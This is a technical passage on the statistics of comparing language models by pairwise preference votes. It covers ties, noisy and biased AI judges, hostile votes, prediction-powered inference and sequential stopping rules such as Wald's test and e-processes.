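With the correlations from the examples, and with five judgments per prompt and 13 per rater, this comes to 1.6, so detecting an average margin of 0.05 takes about 1,680 judgments. Using each prompt only once would reduce that to 1,300, and also using each rater only once would bring it back to 1,051.

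## What ties and imperfect judges do to the count

The 1,051 judgments in the running example are all decisive, and they come from the judges whose preferences the team wants to know. In practice, many votes are ties, and the judge is often a substitute, such as a language model used in place of a firm's customers. Ties and random mistakes increase the number of judgments a team needs. Consistent biases are worse, because collecting more judgments doesn't correct them.

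### Ties

If a share t of judgments are ties, a team that needs n decisive judgments has to collect about n/(1 − t) in total. Tang, Zhang and colleagues report in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) that roughly 30–40% of the votes in three Arena data sets are ties. To get 1,051 decisive votes, the team needs about 1,500 votes if 30% are ties and about 1,750 if 40% are.

Dropping the ties loses nothing if they are equally common whether or not judges prefer one model. A tie is then equally likely under both hypotheses, so it adds ln 1 = 0 to the score. This condition seems to roughly hold on Arena. Tang and colleagues found that ties were about equally common whatever the gap between the models' ratings, except in the tenth of votes with the widest gaps, where they were 4–11% rarer. Ties depended more on the prompt. They were 37% more likely on prompts that GPT-4.1 had rated very easy,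 and 35% more likely on those it had rated highly objective. Rating systems also predicted later votes slightly better when they ignored ties.

Some teams keep the ties and count each as half a win. B's average score is then 1/2 + (1 − t)δ, so with 30% ties a margin of 0.05 shrinks to 0.035. The variance also shrinks, from 1/4 to (1 − t)/4, because a tie is never far from the average. Since the count is proportional to the variance divided by the squared margin, it becomes

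n = 2.63(1 − t)/((1 − t)²δ²) = 2.63/((1 − t)δ²),

which is about 1,500 again. Putting 0.035 into 2.63/δ² without changing the variance gives about 2,145, which is 43% too many.

The larger figure would be right if the judges had no tie button and tossed a coin whenever they would have called a tie. But a judge who has to choose may still have a slight preference. In the example, removing the tie button saves judgments only if these would-be ties favour B by a margin of at least 0.023, nearly half the margin in the other votes.

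Some ties come from how the judge is asked to evaluate the answers. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), an AI judge that scored answers separately gave both the same score in 59.8% of 7,000 pairs. When it compared the answers directly, it called 3.9% of the pairs ties, and its effective accuracy at picking the better answer rose from 60.5% to 80.6%.

McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar published in 1947, likewise drops the questions on which two models tie. If b is the number of questions that only B gets right and a the number that only A gets right, the test statistic is

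(b − a)²/(b + a),

and the difference is significant at the 5% level if this exceeds 3.84. Suppose B alone is right on 60 of 1,000 questions and A alone on 40. The statistic is 400/100 = 4, just enough. For preferences, wins take the place of b and a, so the 56–44 result gives 1.44. A benchmark often has far more "ties" than a preference study. If the models differ on only 10% of questions and B wins 60% of those, the test needs 263 such questions, or 2,630 in all.

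Ties change how many net wins a given margin represents. A win rate of 0.55 among decisive judgments means 10 net wins per 100 judgments if there are no ties, but only 7 if 30% are ties. With 30% ties, the firm that needed 8 net wins per 100 tasks to justify a more expensive model would need a margin of 0.057 instead of 0.04. It would need fewer judgments in total, about 1,150 instead of 1,640, because ties reduce the variance.

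### When a tie hides a real difference

AI judges often favour answers that merely look well sourced, so developers instruct them to ignore citations and formatting. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, tested what else these instructions do. With a plain prompt, GPT-5.5 chose a citation-styled answer over a slightly more specific one without that styling in 50.5% of pairs. The strictest prompts reduced that share to zero, and the judges still picked the correct answer at least 93% of the time when the other was clearly wrong.

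But the judges also began to call ties when one answer was moderately better. Zhao and colleagues used 100 pairs in which both answers were correct but one left out a step in its reasoning. Two human annotators both preferred the complete answer in 91 of them. Some judges called ties on some of these 91 pairs even when the prompt was not the strictest one. Removing the citations from both answers before asking for a comparison restored 96.5–100% of the correct choices.

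A tie can mean that the answers are equivalent, that the difference is too small for people to agree on, or that the judge missed a real difference. The first two are harmless, but the third can hide which model is better. Suppose each model is clearly better on 35 of 100 prompts, while B is moderately better on 20 and A on 10. A good judge would give B 55 wins and A 45. A judge that calls every moderate difference a tie would give each model 35 wins, so no number of its judgments would reveal B's lead.

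### What recording only the winner discards

A vote for B counts the same whether B's answer was slightly or far better. To see how much information this loses, suppose the strength of preference for B varies across prompts along a normal curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If μ is small, B's margin over 50% is about 0.4μ/σ. A test that uses the strengths themselves needs (1.96 + 1.28)²σ²/μ² judgments. The sign test, which uses only the votes, needs π/2 times as many, so its efficiency is 2/π, or about 64%.

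Judges can rate the strength of a preference on a scale, though they can't report it exactly. In *Before the Action* (2026), an AI judge says which model's output is better or much better, or that the two are about equal, so each model gets 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 or 0 of the win. The table shows how many judgments different scales would need in the normal case if B had a win rate of 0.55 when judges had to choose. It assumes that judges call the closest 30% of comparisons ties and, on the five-level scale, call the most lopsided 20% "much better".

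| What the judge records | Judgments needed |
|---|---|
| Winner only | 1,051 |
| Winner or tie | about 850 |
| Five levels | about 730 |
| Exact strength | about 670 |

Five levels recover most of the loss. Allowing ties also helps, because in this model a forced choice between two almost equal answers is nearly random.

The advantage depends on the shape of the curve. A few extreme differences can make the average strength unstable, and recording only the winner can then be more efficient. For a double-exponential curve, which has a sharper peak and longer tails than a normal curve, the sign test needs only half as many judgments as a test of the average. Grades can also measure something different from the win rate. If B is slightly better on 55% of prompts and much worse on the rest, B has the higher win rate but A has the higher average grade.

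### Random mistakes

Suppose a team wants to know what experts prefer but uses a cheaper judge, who matches the expert preference with probability q and otherwise gives the opposite answer at random. B wins a judgment if the experts prefer B and the judge is right, or if they prefer A and the judge is wrong, so the observed win rate is

q(1/2 + δ) + (1 − q)(1/2 − δ) = 1/2 + (2q − 1)δ.

In information theory, an imperfect judge is a noisy channel that flips each bit with probability 1 − q. The information in one judgment falls from about 2δ² to 2(2q − 1)²δ² nats, and no later analysis can recover the rest. At q = 0.8, 36% remains, so telling the models apart requires 1/0.36, or about 2.8, times as many judgments.

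| Agreement with the target preference (q) | Multiplier | Judgments for a true margin of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1,051 |
| 90% | 1.6 | 1,642 |
| 80% | 2.8 | 2,919 |
| 70% | 6.25 | 6,568 |
| 60% | 25 | 26,269 |

AI judges can be near the lower end of this range when they stand in for individual people. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, Xu and Sun (2026) had GPT-5.2 judge 39,716 Arena comparisons in which a person had picked a winner. GPT-5.2 chose the same winner 68.34% of the time. If its disagreements were random, the multiplier would be 7.4.

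The multiplier applies only when the judge is a substitute for the people whose preferences the team wants to measure. If the team wants to know what Arena's visitors prefer, the visitors' differences in taste are part of the win rate, not mistakes. A planning margin taken from earlier votes by the same kind of judge has already shrunk, so it needs no further correction.

Having three judges vote on each prompt reduces the number of prompts needed but increases the total number of votes. If each judge is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. The study would then need about 1,680 prompts and more than 5,000 votes, compared with 2,919 prompts with one vote each.

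### Systematic errors

A judge may also favour one model for reasons unrelated to the preference the team wants to measure. If this adds a bias b to B's win rate, the observed margin approaches (2q − 1)δ + b, and collecting more judgments does not remove b. Suppose the models are equally good and the bias is 0.02 in B's favour. A team testing at the 5% level would then wrongly conclude that the models differ about 24% of the time with 1,000 judgments and 98% of the time with 10,000.

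Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that a judge that agrees with the truth 85% of the time can still be off by 0.15 in the win rate if all its mistakes favour the same model. Real judges' mistakes can be very lopsided. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared GPT-4o-mini's choices with human votes on Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a sample of about 40, it matched 81% of the votes for Claude but only 50% of those for Gemini. People preferred Claude 49.6% of the time, but a judge with those error rates would put the figure at about 65%.

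Randomising the order of the answers prevents one kind of bias. If a judge favours whichever answer comes first, by the same amount for both models, B gains when it is first and loses equally when it is second, so the bias averages out without requiring more judgments. If a judge instead picks the first answer on a fifth of the prompts regardless of content, randomising still removes the bias but leaves only 80% of the margin, so the study needs 1.6 times as many judgments.

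The team can have an AI judge compare each pair of answers in both orders and treat contradictory verdicts as a tie. In the example, this reduces the number of prompts needed from 1,642 to about 1,314, because it identifies the prompts on which the verdict didn't depend on the answers' content. But it takes about 2,630 calls to the judge, so it's worthwhile only if calls are cheap compared with prompts and answers.

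Changing the order of the answers can't correct a judge's preference for something in the answers themselves. *Judging the Judges* (2026) measured the biases of five AI judges on MT-Bench and found a position bias of at most 0.04, but a style bias of 0.10 to 0.76. Three judges preferred longer answers, Claude preferred concise ones and GPT-4o was nearly neutral, so switching judges could reverse the result of a close comparison. AI judges also tend to favour their own answers. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) cites evidence that they favour answers from similar models too, so a judge other than A or B may still be biased if it is similar to one of them.

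*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves that, without further assumptions, a team can't estimate a judge's length bias from the votes and subtract it. In the paper's model, each answer has a quality θ and a length x, and the judge responds to θ + cx, where c is the length bias. Increasing c and lowering the quality of the long answers to match leaves the probability of every vote unchanged. In 48 sets of real AI judgments, the votes contained 0.0000 nats of information about c, and collecting 26 times as many votes didn't help.

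Position bias is different because the same two answers can appear in either order. The equivalent for length is to have the judge compare a short and a long version of the same content. When Xu and colleagues did this, the information about c rose from zero to 172.7 nats. They also found strong length bias in cheap judges and none in the most capable ones, so a team should test its own judge for length bias before correcting for it.

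Feuer and colleagues instead shrink the judge's scores towards a central value and add random noise, so that a measured bias affects the result less. This can prevent false confidence, but it doesn't correct the average, so if bias has put the wrong model ahead, that model will still tend to be ahead.

### Hostile votes

Some voters may want a particular model to win. If 10% of votes always go to A and the rest are honest, B's observed win rate is 0.9p, where p is B's win rate among the honest votes. The observed rate is 0.5 when p is 0.556, so the hostile votes hide an honest preference of 55.6% for B. Smaller leads are much easier to hide. About 1.4% of votes would be enough to cancel a 5-point Elo lead like the one at the top of Arena's November leaderboard.

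A team that doesn't know which model the hostile voters favor has to allow for both possibilities. If honest voters have no preference and the 10% of votes that are hostile all go to B, B's win rate rises to 0.55, so only a win rate above 0.55 is evidence that B is better. If the hostile votes go to A instead, B exceeds 0.55 only when its win rate among honest voters is above 0.611. No number of votes can reliably establish a smaller lead. When B's win rate among honest voters is 0.65, the team needs about 2,100 votes, compared with 117 if all votes are honest.

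This is a simple case of robust testing, which Peter Huber introduced in 1965. He showed that the hardest version of such a problem is an ordinary test between two "least favourable" distributions, here coins with win rates of 0.55 and 0.585. His test also limits the influence of extreme observations, but that doesn't help with votes, because a hostile vote looks just like an honest one.

*On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* proves that even slightly underestimating the hostile share can make a test fail completely as the data grow. For example, if the team allows for 10% but 12% of votes are fraudulently cast for B, B will have a win rate of 0.56 even when the two models are equally good. A large enough study will almost always declare B better.

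### Combining AI judgments with human votes

Human votes can correct an AI judge's bias without anyone having to identify its cause. Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, does this in three steps:

1. An AI judge compares the models on a large number of prompts, N.
2. People and the AI judge both vote on a smaller random sample of n other prompts.
3. The team takes the AI's win rate on the large set and subtracts the average amount by which the AI exceeded the human votes on the small one.

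Suppose an AI judge picks B in 60% of 10,000 comparisons. On another 500 comparisons, judged by both the AI and people, the AI picks B 61% of the time and people pick B 54% of the time. The AI overstates B's win rate by 7 points, so the corrected estimate is 53%. The corrected estimate is unbiased regardless of the AI judge's errors.

It isn't necessarily more precise than the human votes alone. The variance of the estimate is

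Var(AI vote)/N + Var(AI vote − human vote)/n.

The first term is small because there are many AI votes, so the second one matters most. If the AI and the people agree on 75% of the 500 prompts, the standard error is 0.023. The human votes alone would give 0.022, so the 10,000 AI judgments don't reduce the standard error. Near an even split, plain PPI helps only if agreement is above about 75%.

An improved version, PPI++, gives the AI votes less weight when they are less informative. It starts from the human win rate and adds λ times the difference between the AI's win rates on the large and small sets. With the best choice of λ, the variance is

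(Var(human vote)/n) × (1 − ρ²N/(N + n)),

where ρ is the correlation between the AI's vote and the human one. In the example, ρ² is about 0.25 and the standard error falls to about 0.020. PPI++ can therefore reduce the number of human votes by at most a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), even with unlimited AI votes. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method can do better with the same kind of data.

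Near an even split, and if the AI's mistakes are equally common in both directions, ρ is 2q − 1. The number of human votes needed to detect a margin of 0.05 is then:

| AI agreement with human votes | Human votes needed, with unlimited AI votes |
|---|---|
| No AI judge | 1,051 |
| 70% | 883 |
| 80% | 673 |
| 85% | 536 |
| 90% | 379 |

With ten AI-only votes for every human one, the figure at 80% agreement rises from 673 to about 710.

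When one model wins most of the time, a judge's agreement rate with people can be misleading. Xu and Sun used an AI judge to estimate how often GPT-4-1106-Preview beat other models. The judge agreed with 72.05% of human votes, but its correlation with them was only 0.18, so PPI++ could save at most about 3% of the human votes. People chose GPT-4-1106-Preview 76% of the time, so always picking it would have matched their votes more often than the judge did. Xu and Sun got better results by training a classifier to predict where the judge would agree with people and using only those AI votes.

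Close comparisons also showed little gain, if any. On three pairs of models with human win rates between 45% and 52%, Chen, Lu and colleagues used human votes on 10% of the prompts and AI votes on the rest. PPI++ gave 90% confidence intervals with average widths of 0.27 to 0.30. An older method, which estimates the judge's two error rates and corrects for them, gave 0.76 to 0.96. But by the usual formula, the 41 to 49 human votes alone would have given about 0.23 to 0.26, so the AI votes don't seem to have helped.

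Dorner and colleagues proved the best-known limit on these methods. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased method can reduce the number of human labels by more than half. Formally, the judge's agreement with the true scores must be at least 0.5 and at most the evaluated model's average score. An example is a judge that gets 80% of a benchmark's questions right and evaluates a newer model that gets 85%. The theorem also assumes that every score is 0 or 1 and that the team chooses the labelled items at random.

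The theorem formally covers preferences, but it rarely applies to close comparisons. For preferences, the "score" is the win rate, so at a win rate of 0.55 the theorem requires that the judge agree with people between 50% and 55% of the time. Any useful judge agrees more often than that, so only the general limit of 1/(1 − ρ²) applies, which exceeds two once agreement passes about 85%.

Still, a factor of about two may be close to the practical limit, because people disagree. If the 77% agreement among the experts in *VisionArena* is typical, even an AI that predicted exactly what share of people would prefer each answer would have a ρ² of only 0.54 near an even split and cut the number of human votes needed by a factor of 2.2. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 agreed with experts 85% of the time, Dorner and colleagues found reductions close to a factor of two for some models, but none that reached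 it.

Some methods may save more by giving up the guarantee of no bias. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) restrict the judge's error rates to a plausible range estimated from the human labels. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, or about 30% when they also grouped items by the judge's confidence. That trade is reasonable for estimating how often a model fails, but riskier for comparing two models when the margin is only 0.01 or 0.02, since a small bias could decide the winner.

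PPI also requires the prompts with human votes to be a random sample. If a team sends people only the prompts on which the AI seems unsure, the correction will be wrong for the rest unless the analysis accounts for that selection. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most applications of PPI to AI evaluation also assume that earlier votes don't influence which comparisons people see next. The paper develops a version for leaderboards that choose each pair of models based on the results so far.

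## Stopping as soon as the evidence suffices

So far, the team has chosen the number of judgments in advance and tested the result once. Suppose it plans to collect 1,051 judgments, and B has won 330 of the first 550. The team might avoid paying for the other 501 by stopping early, but it needs a test that allows for this. If it stops as soon as an ordinary 5% test becomes significant, it will raise false alarms far more than 5% of the time.

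### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

If judges have no preference, B's share of wins drifts above and below one half by chance. Each check is another opportunity to mistake one of these swings for a real preference. A team that makes this mistake stops collecting judgments, so later ones can't correct it.

*Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives the overall false-alarm rate when researchers repeat a two-sided 5% test at equally spaced points on normally distributed data. *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* gives the rate for binary data tested after every observation, which is the same as running a sign test after every judgment.

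| Number of checks | Bell-curve data | Sign test after every judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | – |
| 2 | 8% | – |
| 5 | 14% | – |
| 10 | 19% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 25% | 10.7% |
| 50 | 32% | 17.1% |
| 100 | 37% | 22.7% |
| 1,000 | 53% | – |

The sign test has fewer false alarms because wins come in whole numbers. Its false-alarm rate at each check is usually below 5%, and no result can be significant before the sixth judgment. The bell-curve column suits a team that checks a study of 1,000 judgments after every 100, since each batch is large.

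With unlimited checks, the false-alarm rate reaches 100%. By the law of the iterated logarithm, a fair coin's lead, measured in standard deviations, keeps returning to about √(2 ln ln n). This quantity grows extremely slowly but without limit, so the lead eventually passes 1.96 or any other fixed threshold.

Leaderboards have the same problem. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally accurate models on 2,000 test items and checked the ranking 200 times. Standard methods set to a 5% error rate produced at least one false result about the ranking in 30% to 51% of simulations. With a single planned check, they were wrong less than 4% of the time.

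### Planning the checks in advance

The simplest remedy is to decide in advance how many times to look and use the same stricter threshold at each look. The statistician Klim McPherson calculated in 1974 that ten looks at a threshold of 1.07% give an overall false-alarm rate of 5%, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. After 1,051 judgments, B would then need 568 wins instead of 558. To keep 90% power, the team must raise the maximum number of judgments by about a quarter, but it will usually stop well before that if the margin is as large as planned.

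*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to 206 models that handle images and text. It checked results after every 100 items and used the same threshold at each look, a design that Stuart Pocock proposed for clinical trials in 1977. A user who needed a model's score only to within 2.5 points could skip 80% of the evaluation. The method also lets a team stop when a meaningful difference has become unlikely, or when the models are close enough to count as equivalent. The main restriction is that the team must fix the number of looks before it starts.

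### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

In the 1940s, Abraham Wald developed a test that allows a look after every observation. To compare a win rate of 0.50 with one of 0.55, it works as follows:

1. Choose the error rates, here α = 0.025 and β = 0.10.
2. Start the score at 0. Add ln 1.1 = 0.0953 for each win by B and subtract 0.1054 for each win by A.
3. If the score reaches ln((1 − β)/α) = ln 36 = 3.58, stop and declare B better.
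4. If it falls to ln(β/(1 − α)) = −2.28, stop and conclude that B is not better.
5. Otherwise, collect another judgment.

The score is the running log-likelihood ratio from earlier sections. An α of 0.025 makes the test comparable to the two-sided 5% test, which allows a 2.5% false positive rate in each direction and needs 1,051 judgments.

The thresholds follow from the definition of the score. Every string of results that ends at the upper threshold is at least 36 times as probable with a win rate of 0.55 as with 0.50. These strings have a total probability of about 0.90 if the win rate is 0.55, so their total probability is at most about 0.90/36 = 0.025 if it is 0.50. The same reasoning gives the lower threshold.

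The team declares B better once B has won at least 0.525n + 17.9 of n judgments, and stops without declaring B better if B has won 0.525n − 11.3 or fewer. After 550 judgments the threshold for declaring B better is 307 wins, so a team using this test would have stopped before B reached 330.

The average length of the test is the average final score divided by the average change per judgment. If the win rate is 0.55, the score ends near 3.58 in 90% of studies and near −2.28 in the rest, for an average of 3.00 nats. Each judgment adds an average of 0.00501 nats, the KL divergence, so the test takes about 600 judgments on average. If the win rate is 0.50, the average final score is −2.13 and the average change is −0.00503, so the test takes about 425 judgments on average.

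| True win rate | Average number of judgments | Studies that take more than 1,051 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 425 | 6% |
| 0.525 | 810 | 26% |
| 0.55 | 600 | 12% |
| 0.60 | 240 | under 0.1% |

(These figures are slightly low, because the last judgment usually carries the score a little past the threshold.)

At 0.525 the score has almost no tendency to rise or fall, so only chance moves it to a threshold. The average number of judgments is then the product of the distances to the two thresholds divided by the average squared change, or 3.58 × 2.28/0.01004, about 810. Even this average is below 1,051, but about 7% of studies at 0.525 take more than 2,000 judgments. A team with a strict budget therefore needs to cap the number of judgments, and has to adjust the thresholds slightly to keep the same power.

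Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with error rates at least as low has a smaller average length at either of the two chosen win rates. Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014), in *On the Complexity of A/B Testing*, prove a general inequality that makes this plausible. Applied to preference judgments, it implies that the average information collected can't be less than the KL divergence between the verdicts under the two hypotheses. If B's win rate is 0.55, the verdict favours B with probability 0.90, and if it is 0.50, with probability 0.025. The divergence is

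0.90 ln(0.90/0.025) + 0.10 ln(0.10/0.975) = 3.00 nats,

which is almost exactly what Wald's test uses. The fixed test uses 5.25 nats because it continues even when the result is already clear. The optimality covers only the two chosen win rates, and other tests have a smaller average length at 0.525.

### Evidence as a gambler's wealth

Wald's test requires the team to choose a margin, and its guarantee holds only if the team follows the stopping rule. An e-process is a more flexible running measure of evidence that starts at 1 and rarely grows large if there is no difference between the models. It can be thought of as the wealth of an imaginary gambler who bets that judges prefer B.

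Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons*, use the following version. Before each judgment, the gambler chooses a number ν between 1/2 and 1. The wealth then changes to

new wealth = old wealth × [1 + 4(ν − 1/2)(y − 1/2)],

where y is 1 if B wins and 0 if A wins. A win for B multiplies the wealth by 2ν, and a win for A multiplies it by 2(1 − ν). With ν = 0.55, the factors are 1.1 and 0.9, so the logarithm of the wealth is Wald's score. But the gambler may also change ν after every judgment, as long as the choice depends only on past results.

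If judges have no preference, the average factor is ½ × 2ν + ½ × 2(1 − ν) = 1. The game is fair, so no betting strategy can raise the gambler's average wealth above 1. Jean Ville showed in 1939 that the probability of the gambler's wealth ever reaching 1/α is at most α. To see why, suppose the gambler quits on reaching 1/α. If this happens with probability x, the average wealth is at least x/α, and since the average can't exceed 1, x can't exceed α.

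A team that accepts a 5% false-alarm rate can therefore declare B better once the wealth reaches 20, however often it checks the results. The 56–44 result gives a gambler who always uses ν = 0.55 a wealth of only about 2. The team could then collect more judgments without invalidating the test, which isn't true of an ordinary test.

If either model might be better, the team needs a second gambler who bets on A. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues stop when either gambler's wealth reaches 1/α, which keeps the chance of choosing the worse model to at most α. If the models might be exactly equal, either gambler could reach the threshold by luck, so they recommend raising it to 2/α, or 40 for a 5% test.

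These rules have no lower threshold, so a study of two identical models usually continues until the budget runs out. Rui Gao's *Deadline-Valid Replay* compared ways of running a language model under a time limit, and no comparison reached the required wealth of 20. The largest value was 3.675.

### The best bet

When B's true win rate is p, the logarithm of the wealth grows on average by

p ln(2ν) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − ν))

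per judgment. This average is the growth rate. Its derivative with respect to ν is p/ν − (1 − p)/(1 − ν), which is zero when ν = p. The gambler should therefore bet according to the true win rate, and putting ν = p into the formula gives

p ln(p/½) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/½) = KL(p‖½).

The growth rate equals the KL divergence because the betting factor, 2ν or 2(1 − ν), is the likelihood ratio between a coin with bias ν and a fair coin. At p = 0.55, the log of the wealth grows by 0.00501 nats per judgment on average, so the wealth reaches 40 after an average of about ln 40/0.00501, or 740, judgments. Wald's test needs fewer, about 600, mainly because it misses a real difference 10% of the time, while an e-process with this bet eventually detects it.

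With any other ν, the growth rate is KL(p‖½) − KL(p‖ν). If the true win rate is 0.55, a gambler who uses ν = 0.525 still gets 75% of the maximum growth rate, but one who uses ν = 0.60 has a slightly negative growth rate and will probably never reach the threshold. Underestimating the margin is therefore much safer than overestimating it.

### What an unknown margin costs

A gambler who doesn't know p can estimate it from past judgments, as Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues do. After t judgments, the estimate has an average squared error of about 1/(4t). The divergence between two nearly even coins is about twice the squared difference in their probabilities, so the gambler loses about 1/(2t) nats on the next judgment compared with knowing p. Over n judgments, these losses add up to about half the natural logarithm of n.

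Alternatively, the team can divide the initial stake among many gamblers, each with a different fixed ν, and add up their wealth. Most of them lose, but those whose ν is close to the true win rate eventually dominate the total. If the stakes cover all values of ν from 0 to 1 in proportion to 1/√(ν(1 − ν)), a standard choice, the logarithm of the total is about

n KL(p̂‖½) − ½ ln n − 0.23,

where p̂ is B's observed share of wins. The stakes include bets on both models, so a two-sided 5% test needs a total wealth of 20, or 3.00 nats. At a margin of 0.05, the stopping point to first order is the solution of

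0.00501n = 3.00 + 0.23 + ½ ln n,

which is roughly 1,365 judgments, or 6.83 nats. This is more than the 1,051 of a fixed test designed for that margin. But if the true margin is 0.10, the same e-process stops after about 300 judgments, while the fixed test still takes 1,051.

Narrowing the range of bets reduces the number of judgments needed. If the team spreads the stakes evenly over win rates from 0.40 to 0.60, the same calculation for a margin of 0.05 gives about 910 judgments. The test remains valid if the true win rate lies outside this range, but it takes longer than necessary to detect very large margins.

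Khosravi and Huo use five gamblers, who stake 3%, 6%, 12%, 25% and 50% of their wealth each time. For preference judgments, these stakes correspond to values of ν from 0.515 to 0.75. The average wealth is always at least a fifth of the best gambler's, so averaging lowers log wealth by at most ln 5 = 1.6 nats, however long the study lasts. At a margin of 0.05, the 12% gambler gets 96% of the maximum growth rate, and a pair of such tests, one for each model, would need about 1,100 judgments or fewer. But a fixed set of bets works poorly when the margin is far too small for the smallest bet. At a margin of 0.0075, for example, the 3% gambler has a growth rate of about zero.

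No method avoids this cost for every possible margin. Roger Farrell proved in 1964 that any test with a fixed false-alarm rate below 100% and no limit on its length needs, for some margins arbitrarily close to zero, an average number of judgments of at least the order of

(1/δ²) ln ln(1/|δ|).

The reason is again the law of the iterated logarithm. If the models are equal, the lead keeps returning to about √(2 ln ln n) standard deviations, so a threshold that chance rarely crosses must grow at about that rate. A real margin produces a lead of about 2δ√n standard deviations, which passes the threshold only when 2δ²n exceeds ln ln n. A fixed test needs 5.25 nats of evidence whatever the margin, but when the margin is unknown and the study has no size limit, the evidence needed increases as the margin shrinks.

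The double logarithm, ln ln(1/δ), grows very slowly. As the margin δ shrinks from 0.05 to 0.001, it rises only from 1.1 to 1.9, while 1/δ² rises by a factor of 2,500. *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (Kaufmann et al., 2014) describes algorithms that achieve this rate, though with large constants. The double logarithm therefore matters more for theory than for planning a study.

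### A fixed budget or a fixed error rate

Kaufmann and colleagues asked whether sequential tests save data when the size of the difference is unknown. They studied A/B testing, in which a company shows each visitor one of two web pages to find which page turns more visitors into customers. With a fixed budget, the company chooses the number of visitors in advance and tries to minimize the chance of error. With a fixed error rate, it chooses an acceptable chance of error ε and tries to minimize the average number of visitors.

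When outcomes are normally distributed with standard deviation σ and means that differ by g, and the company knows the two means but not which page has which, a sequential test needs about 2σ² ln(1/ε)/g² observations on average for small ε. A fixed test needs four times as many, 8σ² ln(1/ε)/g². If the company doesn't know the means, both tests need about 8σ² ln(1/ε)/g². For yes-or-no outcomes, the fixed-error problem is slightly harder than the fixed-budget one.

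In simulations by Kaufmann and colleagues, the best sequential rule needed, on average, at least twice as many observations as a fixed test with the same error rate. An overly cautious threshold tripled the average test length on a difficult problem, while a threshold suited to checking the data only once led to more errors than permitted. They concluded that the main reason to use a sequential test is that the company doesn't have to know in advance how hard the problem is.

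In the A/B problem, the company has two unknown coins, one for each page, and must decide how often to toss each. A preference judgment compares both models at once, so the team has only one unknown coin, which makes the problem easier. Near 50%, detecting a gap of 0.05 between two pages takes four times as many visitors as the number of judgments needed to detect a margin of 0.05 between two models.

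With one coin, fixed and sequential tests perform almost equally well when the team doesn't know the margin. Suppose the win rate is 0.55. If the team collects n judgments and picks the model with more wins, its chance of error falls roughly like e^(−0.00503n). If it instead fixes a very small error rate ε and stops once the evidence suffices, it needs about ln(1/ε)/0.00501 judgments on average. If it knew that the margin was 0.05 but not which model was ahead, it could use Wald's test to compare win rates of 0.45 and 0.55. Each judgment would then provide 0.0201 nats of evidence on average, so the test would need about a quarter as many judgments.

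These results apply when the permitted error is very small, and include only the leading term. For an ordinary 5% test, the choice of bets can move the average number of judgments above or below the fixed number, as the figures of 1,365 and 910 show. An error in the planned margin usually matters more, because doubling the margin cuts the required number to a quarter.

### Leaderboards that people can check at any time

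People read public leaderboards while votes are still coming in, so fixing the number of judgments in advance makes little sense there. In *Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models*, Gu, Sun and colleagues (2026) designed the SERPANT method for this situation. It keeps two e-processes for each pair of models, one for each direction, with a threshold high enough to allow for the number of pairs. If the votes establish that A is better than B and B is better than C, it also ranks A above C. A tournament-like procedure directs new votes to the models hardest to separate.

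Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues instead use a sorting algorithm. Merge sort, for example, needs only about 200 of the 1,035 possible comparisons to rank 46 models. For each comparison, their method chooses informative prompts and collects votes until an e-process identifies a winner. They tested it on existing collections of preferences and measured how well the final ranking agreed with those preferences. The table shows the results for quicksort.

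| Collection | Models | Share of judgments used | Agreement with preferences | Agreement using all judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 46 | 9.7% | 61.0% | 62.6% |
| PPE (Arena votes) | 19 | 21.8% | 59.3% | 59.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 17 | 6.8% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Early stopping accounts for only part of the saving, since the sorting algorithm skips most pairs. The method also accepts a higher chance of error for pairs that are nearly tied. With the same error rate for every pair, quicksort needed 11.5% to 29.7% of the judgments. On PPE, which has fewer than 100 votes for each pair of models, individual comparisons picked the right winner only about 86% of the time. Reaching a wealth of 20 within 100 votes requires a margin of at least about 0.12, so many comparisons probably ran out of votes first.

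Two papers from September 2026 deal with benchmarks on which every model answers the same questions. Khosravi and Huo's method lets the evaluator stop testing each model once that model's position is clear. They ran it on stored results for 395 models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. Determining whether each model belonged in the top three took 6.2% of the full evaluation, because most models were far from third place. For the 20 best models alone, it took 31%. In their simulation with 200 checks, standard methods produced false statements up to 51% of the time, compared with 1.6% for this method.

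However, it couldn't separate close models quickly. Halfway through MMLU, it had ordered half the pairs among the top 20 models, and halfway through ARC-Challenge, a science test, it had ordered none. The survey *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) also warns that separating close models may take almost the whole benchmark.

*Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines repeated runs of the same benchmark. A model's answers vary from run to run, so the ranking does too. In 9 of 20 runs on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the ranking of ten models differed from the 20-run ranking. The paper's method, BB-EDGE, updates its evidence after each complete run. It established the order of 41 of the 45 pairs after two runs, while the next-fastest valid method needed six runs to order as many.

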